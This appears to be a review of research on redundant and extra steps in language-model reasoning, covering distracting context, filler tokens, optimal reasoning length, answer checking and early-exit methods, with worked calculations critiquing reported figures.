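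Adding the novelty filter to an ordinary search with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised accuracy from 41.2% to 45.1% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and from 30.4% to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics. The rest of the search stayed the same, so the comparison is fairly clean. But FOLIO's test set has 204 problems and the MMLU-Pro sample has 280, so the gains amount to eight and five more right answers, which are too few to rule out chance.

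The gains look much larger for the full method, which also favours steps that use neglected earlier conclusions. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accuracy on ProofWriter, another logic set, rose from 48.7% to 66.5%, while the average length of the final solution fell from 1,861 tokens to 1,023. However, Wang and colleagues capped these solutions at 2,048 tokens. Since the original solutions averaged 1,861 tokens, many must have been near the cap, and some were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Cutting repetition helps in that case by letting the model finish, and a higher cap might do the same. A majority vote over several ordinary solutions, with no filter against repetition, already gave 63.5%.

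Pan and colleagues instead trained models to write less. Their method, ChainPrune, samples 16 solutions to each problem and merges steps with nearly the same meaning, as long as swapping one for the other doesn't make the model less certain about the text. It then builds new solutions from the merged steps and trains the model to prefer short correct solutions over ones that are much longer, or longer and wrong.

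A model can write far less without becoming less accurate. After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 93.0% on MATH-500, up from 92.4%. Its correct solutions shrank from an average of 3,709 tokens to 2,170, and the number of redundant steps counted by three language-model judges fell from 132 to 45. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 58.3%.

We can't attribute the higher accuracy to removing redundant steps, because the training also taught the model to avoid wrong solutions. The judges counted 102 faulty steps before training and 43 after. Another comparison in the paper suggests that how the model is trained matters more than how much text is removed. Pan and colleagues trained the same model on the shortest correct solutions without merging any steps. When the model learned only to prefer these solutions over worse ones, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 90.4%. When the training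 also rewarded reproducing the preferred solution, accuracy was 92.8% and the solutions were even shorter.

### Which steps drive the answer?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that forced answers are a misleading measure of which steps matter. Suppose the model chooses a good method early on but finishes the calculation much later. Forced answers stay wrong until the calculation is done, so the calculation appears to matter but the decision that led to it doesn't.

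They instead measure a sentence's importance by restarting the model. From the point just before a sentence, the model writes 100 new continuations, and from the point just after it, another 100. In the first group, they keep only the continuations that replace the sentence with one that has a different meaning. They then compare the final answers in the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the answers have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. If the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations with the sentence but only 40% without it, and 20 in all the rest, the divergence is

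0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75.

Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten hard problems from MATH, with one right and one wrong trace for each. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the answer is 19. As the model pursues its first idea, the share of continuations that end in the right answer falls. In sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share jumps. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't show the sentence's importance, because the model has yet to do the conversion.

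Across all the traces, sentences that calculate something scored as most important when measured by forced answers. Restarting the model gave higher scores to sentences that plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks. A grader could easily mistake a sentence like "Wait, let me reconsider" for filler because it contains no result. Deleting it from the finished trace would probably not change the answer, since the new calculation it prompted would still be there. But if the model had never written it, it might not have done that calculation.

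Low importance on this measure doesn't show that a step is useless. If the model would do the same calculation a few sentences later, replacing the step makes no difference to the answer, even though the solution needs that calculation. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with such cases. They chose problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem that it always solves, every sentence would have an importance close to zero.

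Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. They found components that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often plans, doubts and checks. They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed. Both methods agreed only loosely with the restarts, with average rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking measures a sentence's direct effect on later text, while restarting also captures indirect effects. Blocking attention also makes the model run under abnormal conditions. The ranking of individual sentences therefore depends a lot on the method.

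*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) gives each step a "True Thinking Score", an estimate of how much the step causally contributes to the model's final prediction. It covers eleven models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and calls steps with almost no influence "decorative". More than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on MATH score 0.005 or less. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance, whereas deleting a random half lowered the score of Lee and Yu's model by 15 points. This comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that many steps can be deleted at once if the experimenter chooses them well.

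A decorative step, which the model doesn't use to reach its answer, may not be redundant by a grader's definition. It can be correct and essential to the written argument. Deleting it wouldn't change the model's answer, but a person checking the solution might no longer be able to follow it.

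## Does adding redundant or irrelevant steps lower accuracy?

Researchers can also test redundancy by adding text, which lets them decide exactly what is extra. They have added text to the question, to worked examples in the prompt and to the model's trace, and they have put meaningless filler before the answer. Only text added to the trace closely resembles a redundant step the model writes itself, but most older experiments changed the question or the examples.

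### Irrelevant facts in the question

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 word problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model has to work out how much she spends in a year. The model correctly answered $48. When the problem also mentioned that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months, the model copied out the whole problem and answered $96. It didn't use the irrelevant number, but it also didn't account for each bar lasting two months.

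Shi and colleagues tested 4,000 versions of the problems, each with a different added sentence. With one worked example in the prompt, the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model, fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the altered versions. Codex solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems.

The 95.0% is probably inflated, because Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same prompt solved just 60.3% of all GSM8K development problems. Some of the original successes were probably lucky, and the model might have failed those problems after even a harmless change of wording. Comparing different added sentences avoids this problem, and it shows that sentences on the same topic as the problem lower accuracy more than off-topic ones. Codex was right 63.1% of the time with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% of the time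 with an off-topic one, such as a sentence about somebody's shoe size.

School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model may learn to use every fact in the question. On problems with irrelevant information added, telling Codex that it could ignore such information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking a majority vote over 20 solutions raised it to 88.1%, compared with 96.0% for the same vote on the original problems.

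In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built school-style problems with precisely controlled irrelevant facts. These facts caused mistakes, affecting both which steps the models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic. Training models on problems with strong distractions helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

Extra context can also help if it is related to the question. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". When the prompt began with "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", the top completions shifted to words such as "Spanish". But irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score that most of the tested models gave to the right word.

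### Extra steps in worked examples

A prompt often includes a few solved problems for the model to imitate. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted extra steps into these solutions without changing the questions or the answers. Some of the steps were true but irrelevant. In one base-9 addition example, a statement that there are five oceans on Earth comes right after the calculation of a digit as 5. Other steps were relevant but wrong.

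The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 with three examples in the prompt. In the last two columns, a little under half of the steps in each example are irrelevant or wrong.

| Task | No examples | Clean examples | With irrelevant steps | With wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 7.2% | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| Addition in base 11 | 5.5% | 23.9% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Turning commands into symbols | 8.8% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
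| The same, with longer commands | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Family relations | 40.0% | 45.7% | 41.4% | 28.3% |

Irrelevant steps in the examples lowered accuracy on every task. On the base-9 task, accuracy fell from 39.3% with two irrelevant steps in each solution to 30.3% with four and 26.6% with six. GPT-3.5 still did better with examples containing irrelevant steps than with no examples, whereas examples with wrong steps were worse than no examples on three of the five tasks. Gemini-Pro and Mixtral also lost accuracy when the examples contained irrelevant steps.

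The model may have imitated the examples and put irrelevant facts in its own solutions, or the irrelevant facts in the examples may have made the method harder to pick out. The accuracy figures fit either explanation. Majority voting helped much less here than it did for Shi and colleagues. In base 9, accuracy with voting was 61.5% with clean examples and 36.2% with many irrelevant steps, a larger gap than without voting.

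Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, reported nearly the opposite result. They had GPT-4 lengthen the worked examples by adding steps that explained words, repeated the question, summarised the current state, checked the answer or wrote an equation. With these longer examples, the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3.5 rose from 65.8% to 78.8% on GSM8K and from 93.0% to 99.0% on problems about flipping coins. It fell from 65.0% to 64.0% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and from 73.5% to 71.2% on joining the last letters of names.

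Jin and colleagues intended the added steps to contain no new information, but some clearly advance the solution. One example introduces an unknown x and writes x + 5 − 63 = 14, and solving that equation is most of what the problem requires. The model's answers followed these patterns, so the gains may come from writing equations rather than writing more. The paper also reports accuracy for whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset, which favours the longer examples.

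They also concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy, because one wrong step in each example did little harm in arithmetic. But in the example they show, the wrong step "10 + 8 = 48" comes just before the correct "10 + 38 = 48", so a model can still learn the right method despite the wrong step. When Zhou and colleagues added many more mistakes to examples of a less familiar kind of arithmetic, accuracy collapsed.

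These experiments used models that wrote short solutions. For reasoning models, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that accuracy on two difficult datasets generally rose with the average number of steps but fell with the number of tokens. The models often re-examined their work at length within a single step, so a long trace could have few steps. The finding is only a correlation, but it does not support extending Jin and colleagues' advice from more steps to more text.

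### Thoughts inserted into the model's own trace

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening of the model's trace themselves and let the model continue from there. They tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They also ran some of the tests on two other families of reasoning models. They used four kinds of opening:

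- rambling with no content, such as "Hmm, let me think";
- reasoning about an unrelated question, either in full or cut to its first 10%, 33% or 66%;
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer.

All four openings lowered accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value, which would turn 80% into about 6%. Reasoning about an unrelated question was among the most harmful openings, even though the larger models almost always identified it as unhelpful when Yang and colleagues asked them directly.

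Larger models did no better at recovering from short irrelevant openings. When the trace began with the first 10% of a solution to a different question, the smallest distilled model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it had continued with the wrong question in 28 of them. The model reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check details of the reasoning it was already following.

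Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the opening raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the opening reached a wrong answer or fully solved an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. A general instruction to look out for mistakes had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues' irrelevant openings are much more disruptive than a typical irrelevant step because they introduce another problem before the model has written anything about the right one. In the pen example, the remark that pens are often blue comes after the model has worked out the answer and doesn't add a problem to solve. The result shows that a model can lose track of the question, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a stray remark in the middle of a sound solution.

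The rambling openings are closer to ordinary redundant steps, and they were less harmful than full irrelevant ones. But all 15 also claim to have found the answer without stating it, with phrases such as "So the answer should be this", which could lead a model to stop reasoning too early.

None of the four openings repeats a correct step from the model's own solution. A direct test of repetition would insert a copy of such a step partway through the trace, let the model continue, and compare the result with a run from the same point without the copy.

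### Meaningless filler before the answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens between the question and the answer give it more computation even if they are meaningless. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether this could explain why reasoning improves accuracy. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning trace for each question. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the dots did not improve accuracy over answering immediately, and they lowered it slightly on some sets.

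A model can learn to use filler tokens if it is trained with them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes training a tiny model (34 million parameters) from scratch on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The model learned the task when trained with filler tokens but failed when trained without them, even after five times as many passes through the data. The researchers then retrained only the last attention layer of the successful model to answer from fewer filler tokens. Accuracy was higher with more tokens, which suggests that the model was using them for useful computation.

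More recent large models can use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek and Kimi models with five worked examples that contained filler.

| Model | Task | No filler | With filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | One-fact addition | 54% | about 72% | 100–500 dots, numbers or letters |
| DeepSeek | Two-fact addition | 21.1% | 24.1% | 50 dots |
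| Kimi | Two-fact addition | 27.3% | 35.6% | counting, 50 numbers |
| Kimi K2.5 | Systems of equations | 28.7% | 45.8% | counting, 25 numbers |

In the last row, Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself. The result covers only the attempts in which it did so, which were 71% of attempts when it was told not to reason in words. Filler before the question brought no gain, which makes sense because the model can't start working on a question it hasn't seen.

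Filler now helps some large models, contrary to Lanham and colleagues' earlier finding, but the gains depend on the task and the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three tasks. Every kind of filler helped it count variables, but none helped it with arithmetic, where its accuracy stayed near zero. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it from about 90% to nearly zero. Such lists may lead the model to do something other than answer, such as continue the list. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found similar variation among smaller models. Almost any filler helped the smallest ones, but more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy for every model except one.

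These experiments compare filler with answering immediately. They don't show that filler would improve a trace that already contains useful reasoning steps, since those steps also provide extra computation. In the Qwen3 experiments, filler gave lower accuracy than ordinary written reasoning.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall with length

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a mathematical model of how a solution's length affects its accuracy. Take a sum with T additions, which the language model solves in N steps, doing about T/N additions in each. At each step, it can go wrong by choosing the wrong sub-problem, with probability σ, or by getting the wrong result, with probability E. Apart from a constant factor, the chance of a right answer is

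A = [(1 − σ) × (1 − E)]^N.

More steps make each step easier, so E falls, but they also give the model more chances to go wrong. Suppose there are 24 additions, σ is 1%, and E is 0.2% times the square of the number of additions in the step. Accuracy is then 64% with 3 steps, 77% with 6, 80% with 12 and 75% with 24.

For the formula, Wu and colleagues assume that every step has to be right, that the model can't correct a mistake later, and that there is exactly one correct sub-problem at each point. They also assume that the risk of choosing the wrong sub-problem depends on the size of the whole problem but not on the number of steps in the solution, and that the risk of a wrong result depends on the sub-problem and the model's ability but not on the earlier text.

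The last assumption excludes redundant steps. If the model repeated an earlier calculation, the formula would count the repeat as a mistake, because it isn't the one correct sub-problem. The experiments don't include redundant steps either. Wu and colleagues' example is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, which one solution adds up in six steps of one addition each and another in two steps of three additions each. In both, every step but the last produces the running total that the next step uses. The formula therefore describes how finely to divide necessary work and doesn't cover the effect of adding unnecessary work.

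Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training small GPT-2 models on sums like these, with solutions of different lengths. On sums with 24 additions, a model was 96% accurate with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

This fall is steeper than the formula suggests. If we ignore the constant factor and assume that every step has to be right, 96% accuracy over 5 steps implies an error rate of about 0.8% per step, and 68% over 24 steps implies about 1.6%. The error rate per step doubles, even though each of the 24 steps contains only one addition and should be easier. Steps seem to become less reliable in longer solutions, perhaps because it is harder to keep track of what remains. If so, redundant steps could lower accuracy just by making the solution longer, but this experiment can't show that.

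Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on the hardest problems in MATH, comparing 60 solutions of varying length for each problem. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the larger model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones.

That gap may be exaggerated, because choosing the best length after seeing the results favors lengths that did well by luck. Suppose the 60 solutions to a problem fall evenly into 15 lengths, and each solution has a 50% chance of being right whatever its length. There is then a 62% chance that at least one length has all four solutions right. The longer solutions may also contain both finer steps and redundant ones, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

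Accuracy also rises and then falls with trace length in reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found this pattern for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss when comparing short and long traces of the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain it. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a best length across ten tasks that require logic or keeping track of a changing state.

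Researchers disagree about why there is a best reasoning length. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes it to a balance between underfitting, when the reasoning is too short for the task, and overfitting, when it is too long. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) objects that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty, and derives a best length from a different theory. Both alternatives also predict that more capable models need shorter reasoning, so the fact that larger models do best with fewer steps doesn't favour Wu and colleagues' explanation.

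### When mistakes in extra steps spread

A mistake in a redundant step changes the answer only if it affects what the model does later. Suppose a solution has ten necessary steps, each with a 2% chance of a mistake, and any such mistake makes the answer wrong. Suppose ten redundant steps with the same error rate are then added.

| Solution | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten necessary steps | 0.98^10 | 81.7% |
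| With ten redundant steps, if every mistake in them spreads | 0.98^20 | 66.8% |
| With ten redundant steps, if one mistake in ten spreads | 0.98^10 × 0.998^10 | 80.1% |

The redundant steps lower accuracy by 15 percentage points if every mistake in them changes the final answer, but by less than 2 points if only one in ten does. In the pen example, the model repeats 12/3 = 4 after it has found the answer. If it wrote 12/3 = 5 instead and still answered 8, the mistake would not affect the result. If it used the 5 to recalculate the cost and gave the new result, it would answer 10.

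A redundant step is correct by definition, so a repetition that contains a mistake counts as a wrong step. A study that measures only how redundant steps affect accuracy therefore leaves out the harm from mistaken repetitions.

How often mistakes spread depends heavily on the task. Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one step of a trace and had the model rewrite the rest. Averaged over positions of the mistake, the final answer changed about 52% of the time on AQuA but only about 7% on easy science questions. Rewriting alone may have caused some of these changes. The traces averaged only four sentences, so many of the altered steps were probably necessary. Mistakes in redundant steps would presumably spread less often.

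Redundant steps could also make the necessary ones more reliable. If one in ten mistakes in the redundant steps spreads, the solution with ten extra steps matches the shorter solution's 81.7% accuracy once the extra steps reduce the error rate of the necessary steps from 2% to 1.8%. If they reduce it to 1.5%, accuracy rises to 84.3%. But if every mistake in the redundant steps spreads, the extra steps would have to remove all errors from the necessary steps to match the shorter solution.

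Added steps might help by giving the model more computation, as filler does, or by keeping important facts close to where the model needs them. Jin and colleagues' coin problems are an example of the second. The solution states the coin's position after every person's turn and repeats it after three of the four. One added passage, for instance, says that the coin "remains heads up" and then immediately repeats that it is heads up. The current state is always in the latest sentence, so the model doesn't have to work it out again from the whole list of flips.

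Accuracy on the coin problems rose by six points when Jin and colleagues added steps, but they added several kinds, so we can't attribute the gain to repetition alone. Lee and Yu found a small gain from deleting near-copies of the previous step, which suggests that repetition may lower accuracy. But they deleted the copies after the model had finished reasoning, so their experiment couldn't measure whether the repetition had helped while the model was writing.

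## Does checking after the first answer help or harm?

Reasoning models often keep going after they reach an answer, usually to check it. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) tested five models on five sets of difficult mathematics and science questions in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the model first reached its final answer.

### Locating the first answer

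One way to locate that point is to find the first correct answer. Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, count everything after the first sentence that states it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same starting point in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, an early paper on models that reason too long about easy problems. This rule gives no figure for a trace that never states the right answer.

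The other way is to find where the model settles on its final answer, right or wrong, and count the text after that point. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, prefer this because models also re-check wrong answers. In the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, an average of 39.8% of the text came after the answer when it was right and 42.5% when it was wrong, so a long stretch of checking is no sign that the answer is correct.

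The two rules differ most when the model changes its answer. Suppose it correctly works out that the 12 pens cost 8 pounds, then switches to 6 and gives that as its final answer. If we count from the first correct answer, the reasoning that led to the error is post-answer text. If we count from the final answer, post-answer text starts at the 6. If the model instead goes from 8 to 6 and back to 8, the answer settles only at the second 8. But the formula that Chang and colleagues use and the rule of Min and colleagues would both start at the first 8, because they take the first appearance of the final answer without testing whether it lasts. This may rarely matter, since the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.8% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on MATH-500.

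The share of tokens that come after the first answer depends more on whether the model must have written that answer without being forced to. Min and colleagues forced a trial answer after every step, much as in the search for the critical prefix. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to find each line in which a trace states a candidate answer. It collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which appears in both papers, only 15% of tokens came after the first written answer, compared with at least 41% after the first matching forced answer.

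The problems differ somewhat, but a forced answer can also come much earlier because the model may guess correctly before it has done the work. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. Across the eight models, 15% to 41% of the tokens come after the first written answer, according to the paper's table of token counts (its text gives 17% to 48%).

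### Repaired answers and broken answers

Checking helps if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. If a share p of first answers is right, and checking repairs a share r of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones, then

final accuracy = p + r(1 − p) − bp.

Suppose checking corrects 25% of wrong answers (r) and makes 3% of right answers wrong (b). A model whose first answers are 80% accurate gains 5 points and loses 2.4, so it ends at 82.6%. A model that starts at 95% gains only 1.25 points and loses 2.85, so it ends at 93.4%. Checking improves accuracy only if the model starts below r/(r + b), which is about 89% here. With the same r, a model that starts above that needs a lower b to benefit.

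*REIN* (2026) reports results for a system that drafts an answer, reflects on it and then answers or abstains. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 correct ones wrong (0.9%). This net gain of 60 answers would raise accuracy from 76.7% to 78.5%, or slightly less if the system also abstained on some questions it had drafted correctly. At these rates, reflection would help any model whose drafts are less than about 92% accurate.

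Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of checks left the answer unchanged, and that usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The 2% figure understates how well checking works, because most checks follow a right answer, leaving nothing to correct. If 80% of checks follow right answers, then 2% of all checks is 10% of those that follow wrong answers. A trace also usually contains several checks, so an error can have more than one chance of being corrected. In two small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one 4 to 6% of the time.

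Overall, the checks helped a little. Averaged over the five problem sets, all eight models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers, by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Among the 40 combinations of model and problem set, accuracy rose in 35, stayed the same in two and fell in three.

Accuracy still rose when first answers were already very accurate, unlike in the example above. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 95.2% to 98.4% on MATH-500, which cut its errors by two thirds. The repair rate evidently varies with the kind of problem. A capable model's mistakes on easy problems may be slips that it can detect, while on hard problems it may be unable to do better.

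However, some of these apparent repairs may come from errors in extracting the answers. If the extractor takes half of a two-part answer as the first answer, the complete answer later looks like a repair. Human checkers judged about 6% of a sample of extracted candidate answers faulty, which is more than any model's average gain. Consistent with this explanation, the gain averaged over the eight models was 6.0 points on OlympiadBench and 3.8 on MATH-500, where answers can be expressions or intervals, but only 0.6 on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number. It was 2.1 points on AIME 2025, which also has whole-number answers, so extraction errors probably don't explain all of the gain.

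Models might fix more of their errors if they checked differently. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 reasoning steps by type, mostly with a language model. Checks after the answer were mostly simple self-monitoring (looking over the work for errors) and rarely involved deeper reflection, such as finding the cause of a mistake or changing strategy. Prompting for richer reflection repaired 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had failed.

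All 62 cases were initially failures, so the test couldn't measure how many right answers the prompt would break. If the 69% repair rate held across all wrong answers, a model with 80% of its first answers right would gain nearly 14 percentage points, and the prompt would have to break more than 17% of right answers to cancel that gain. But these cases weren't a random sample of wrong answers, and the prompt might do worse on others.

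### Early exit

If most checks change nothing, a developer could save tokens by stopping the model once it has an answer, which is called early exit. The table shows results from Kang and colleagues for Qwen3-8B and from Min and colleagues for the other two models. Accuracy is the average over five problem sets, which differ between the two papers.

| When the model stops | Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, early exit | Tokens saved |
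|---|---|---|---|---|
| First written answer | Qwen3-8B | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% |
| First or third written answer, depending on the problem | Qwen3-8B | 84.7% | 81.8% | 24.5% |
| Forced answers agree (Answer Convergence) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 35.1% | 81.9% |
| Forced answer is confident (DEER) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 57.9% | 21.5% |
| Steps repeat and forced answers agree (PUMA) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 60.2% | 35.6% |
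| Forced answers agree (Answer Convergence) | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 81.7% | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Forced answer is confident (DEER) | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 81.7% | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| Steps repeat and forced answers agree (PUMA) | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 81.7% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

Stopping at the first written answer saves 30% of tokens and lowers accuracy by 3.8 points. On MATH-500, it halves the tokens, but accuracy falls from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubles. For the second row, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from each problem whether the model would need more than one attempt. This recovered 0.9 points of accuracy but saved fewer tokens, so the accuracy lost per token saved was nearly the same.

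These results also give a rough test of the suspected extraction errors. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 7.6 points between its first and final answers, but stopping it at the first answer lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. This makes sense if some first answers were incomplete rather than wrong, since a model can complete an answer when it writes up the solution. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points after the first answer, but stopping early lowered it by 4.2 points, perhaps because the small model that detects answers sometimes stopped the reasoning too soon.

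PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues, uses redundancy as a signal to stop reasoning. A small model compares each step with the one before. If the new step mostly repeats the old one, PUMA forces a trial answer. It ends the trace if the next redundant step gives the same trial answer, confidence in the first answer was above 98%, and confidence in the second is no more than three points lower. Late in a trace, it can also stop after several redundant steps in a row if they pass a weaker confidence test. Without the redundancy test, PUMA saved more tokens with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (46.0%), but its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

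Min and colleagues say that PUMA may raise accuracy because it stops some models before they move away from a right answer. The rise is doubtful because the average accuracy gives the 30 problems of AIME 2024 the same weight as the 500 of MATH-500, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's ten-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to only three problems. For all three models in the paper's main comparison, accuracy fell slightly on both MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the two largest sets. If every problem counted equally, and OlympiadBench had the 675 problems that Kang and colleagues used, PUMA would lower each model's accuracy by less than one point. That is still a small loss given that PUMA saves 20 to 36% of the tokens.

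The collapse of Answer Convergence shows how unreliable forced answers can be. Min and colleagues applied two simple stopping rules to finished traces. The first rule stopped as soon as a forced answer had more than 95% confidence, and that answer was wrong 44% of the time. The second stopped as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, and their shared answer was wrong 64% of the time. The full traces ended with the right answer in 42% of the first rule's failures and 55% of the second's.

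These repair rates are far higher than *REIN*'s 11%. A forced answer is often a guess the model makes while it is still working, so the reasoning that follows continues the solution rather than checking a finished one. Kang and colleagues found that later reasoning rarely changes the answer, but they studied answers the model wrote down itself, so we can't assume the same holds for forced answers.

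The 44% figure also overstates how risky confidence-based exit is in practice. DEER uses the same 95% threshold and lost only 0.1 and 0.4 points in the table. The test on finished traces tried an answer after every step, so a lucky or overconfident guess had many chances to trigger an exit.

### How models lose a right answer

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls overthinking "verbose" when the model reaches a right answer and keeps it, and "harmful" when the model reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one. Harmful overthinking should be easy to see on very easy questions, because the model should rarely need a second attempt. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) built S1-Bench, a set of 422 questions that small ordinary language models had answered correctly every time in testing.

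QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also got every question right, but they used around 650 to 720 tokens per answer, while the small ordinary models used about 42. For these two models, the extra reasoning wasted tokens but didn't reduce accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was right only 81.5% of the time. A language model checked the traces that ended in wrong answers and found that some contained the right answer. In one case, the reasoning model found the right answer but abandoned it after excessive checking. In another, it mentioned the right answer but rejected it.

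A mention of the right answer in a trace is weak evidence that the model ever settled on it. Some S1-Bench questions ask for a choice between two categories, and a trace that weighs both will mention the right one even if the model never chose it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives stronger evidence from a manual reading of 80 cases in which R1-32B went from a right answer to a wrong one on AIME problems. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. In 16, its exploration led to a different answer, and in 10 the output had degraded.

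In the paper's example, the model answers 220 within 4,000 tokens, flags possible overcounting, and changes its answer to 198 by 8,000 tokens. The paper calls this Problem 7 of the 2024 AIME, but there were two AIME exams that year, and the answers to their seventh problems are 540 and 699. The example is therefore unreliable, so the other 79 cases call for some caution.

A model can also find the right answer and run out of tokens before giving it. Chang and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a limit of 8,192 tokens and searched its unfinished traces for the right answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

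| Problem set | Unfinished traces | Contain the right answer | Share of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 351 of 480 | 40 | 8.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 329 of 480 | 31 | 6.5% |
| AMC | 564 of 1,328 | 233 | 17.5% |
| MATH-500 | 525 of 8,000 | 161 | 2.0% |

On AMC, a set of competition problems, stopping at the right moment could have raised accuracy by up to 17.5 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the right number can appear before the model has settled on it. On average, about 60% of the text in these traces, or roughly 5,000 tokens, came after the right answer.

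Missing answers also explain some of the failures on S1-Bench. The model s1.1-7B failed 11.4% of the time, and nearly all of these responses had no properly separated final answer. Some may have reached the 10,000-token limit. For simple instructions in English, such as a request for text of a given length, this model wrote about 1,900 tokens on average. Small ordinary models used about 8 tokens. Zhang and colleagues observed that reasoning models tend to find an acceptable answer to such requests quickly and then keep exploring alternatives.

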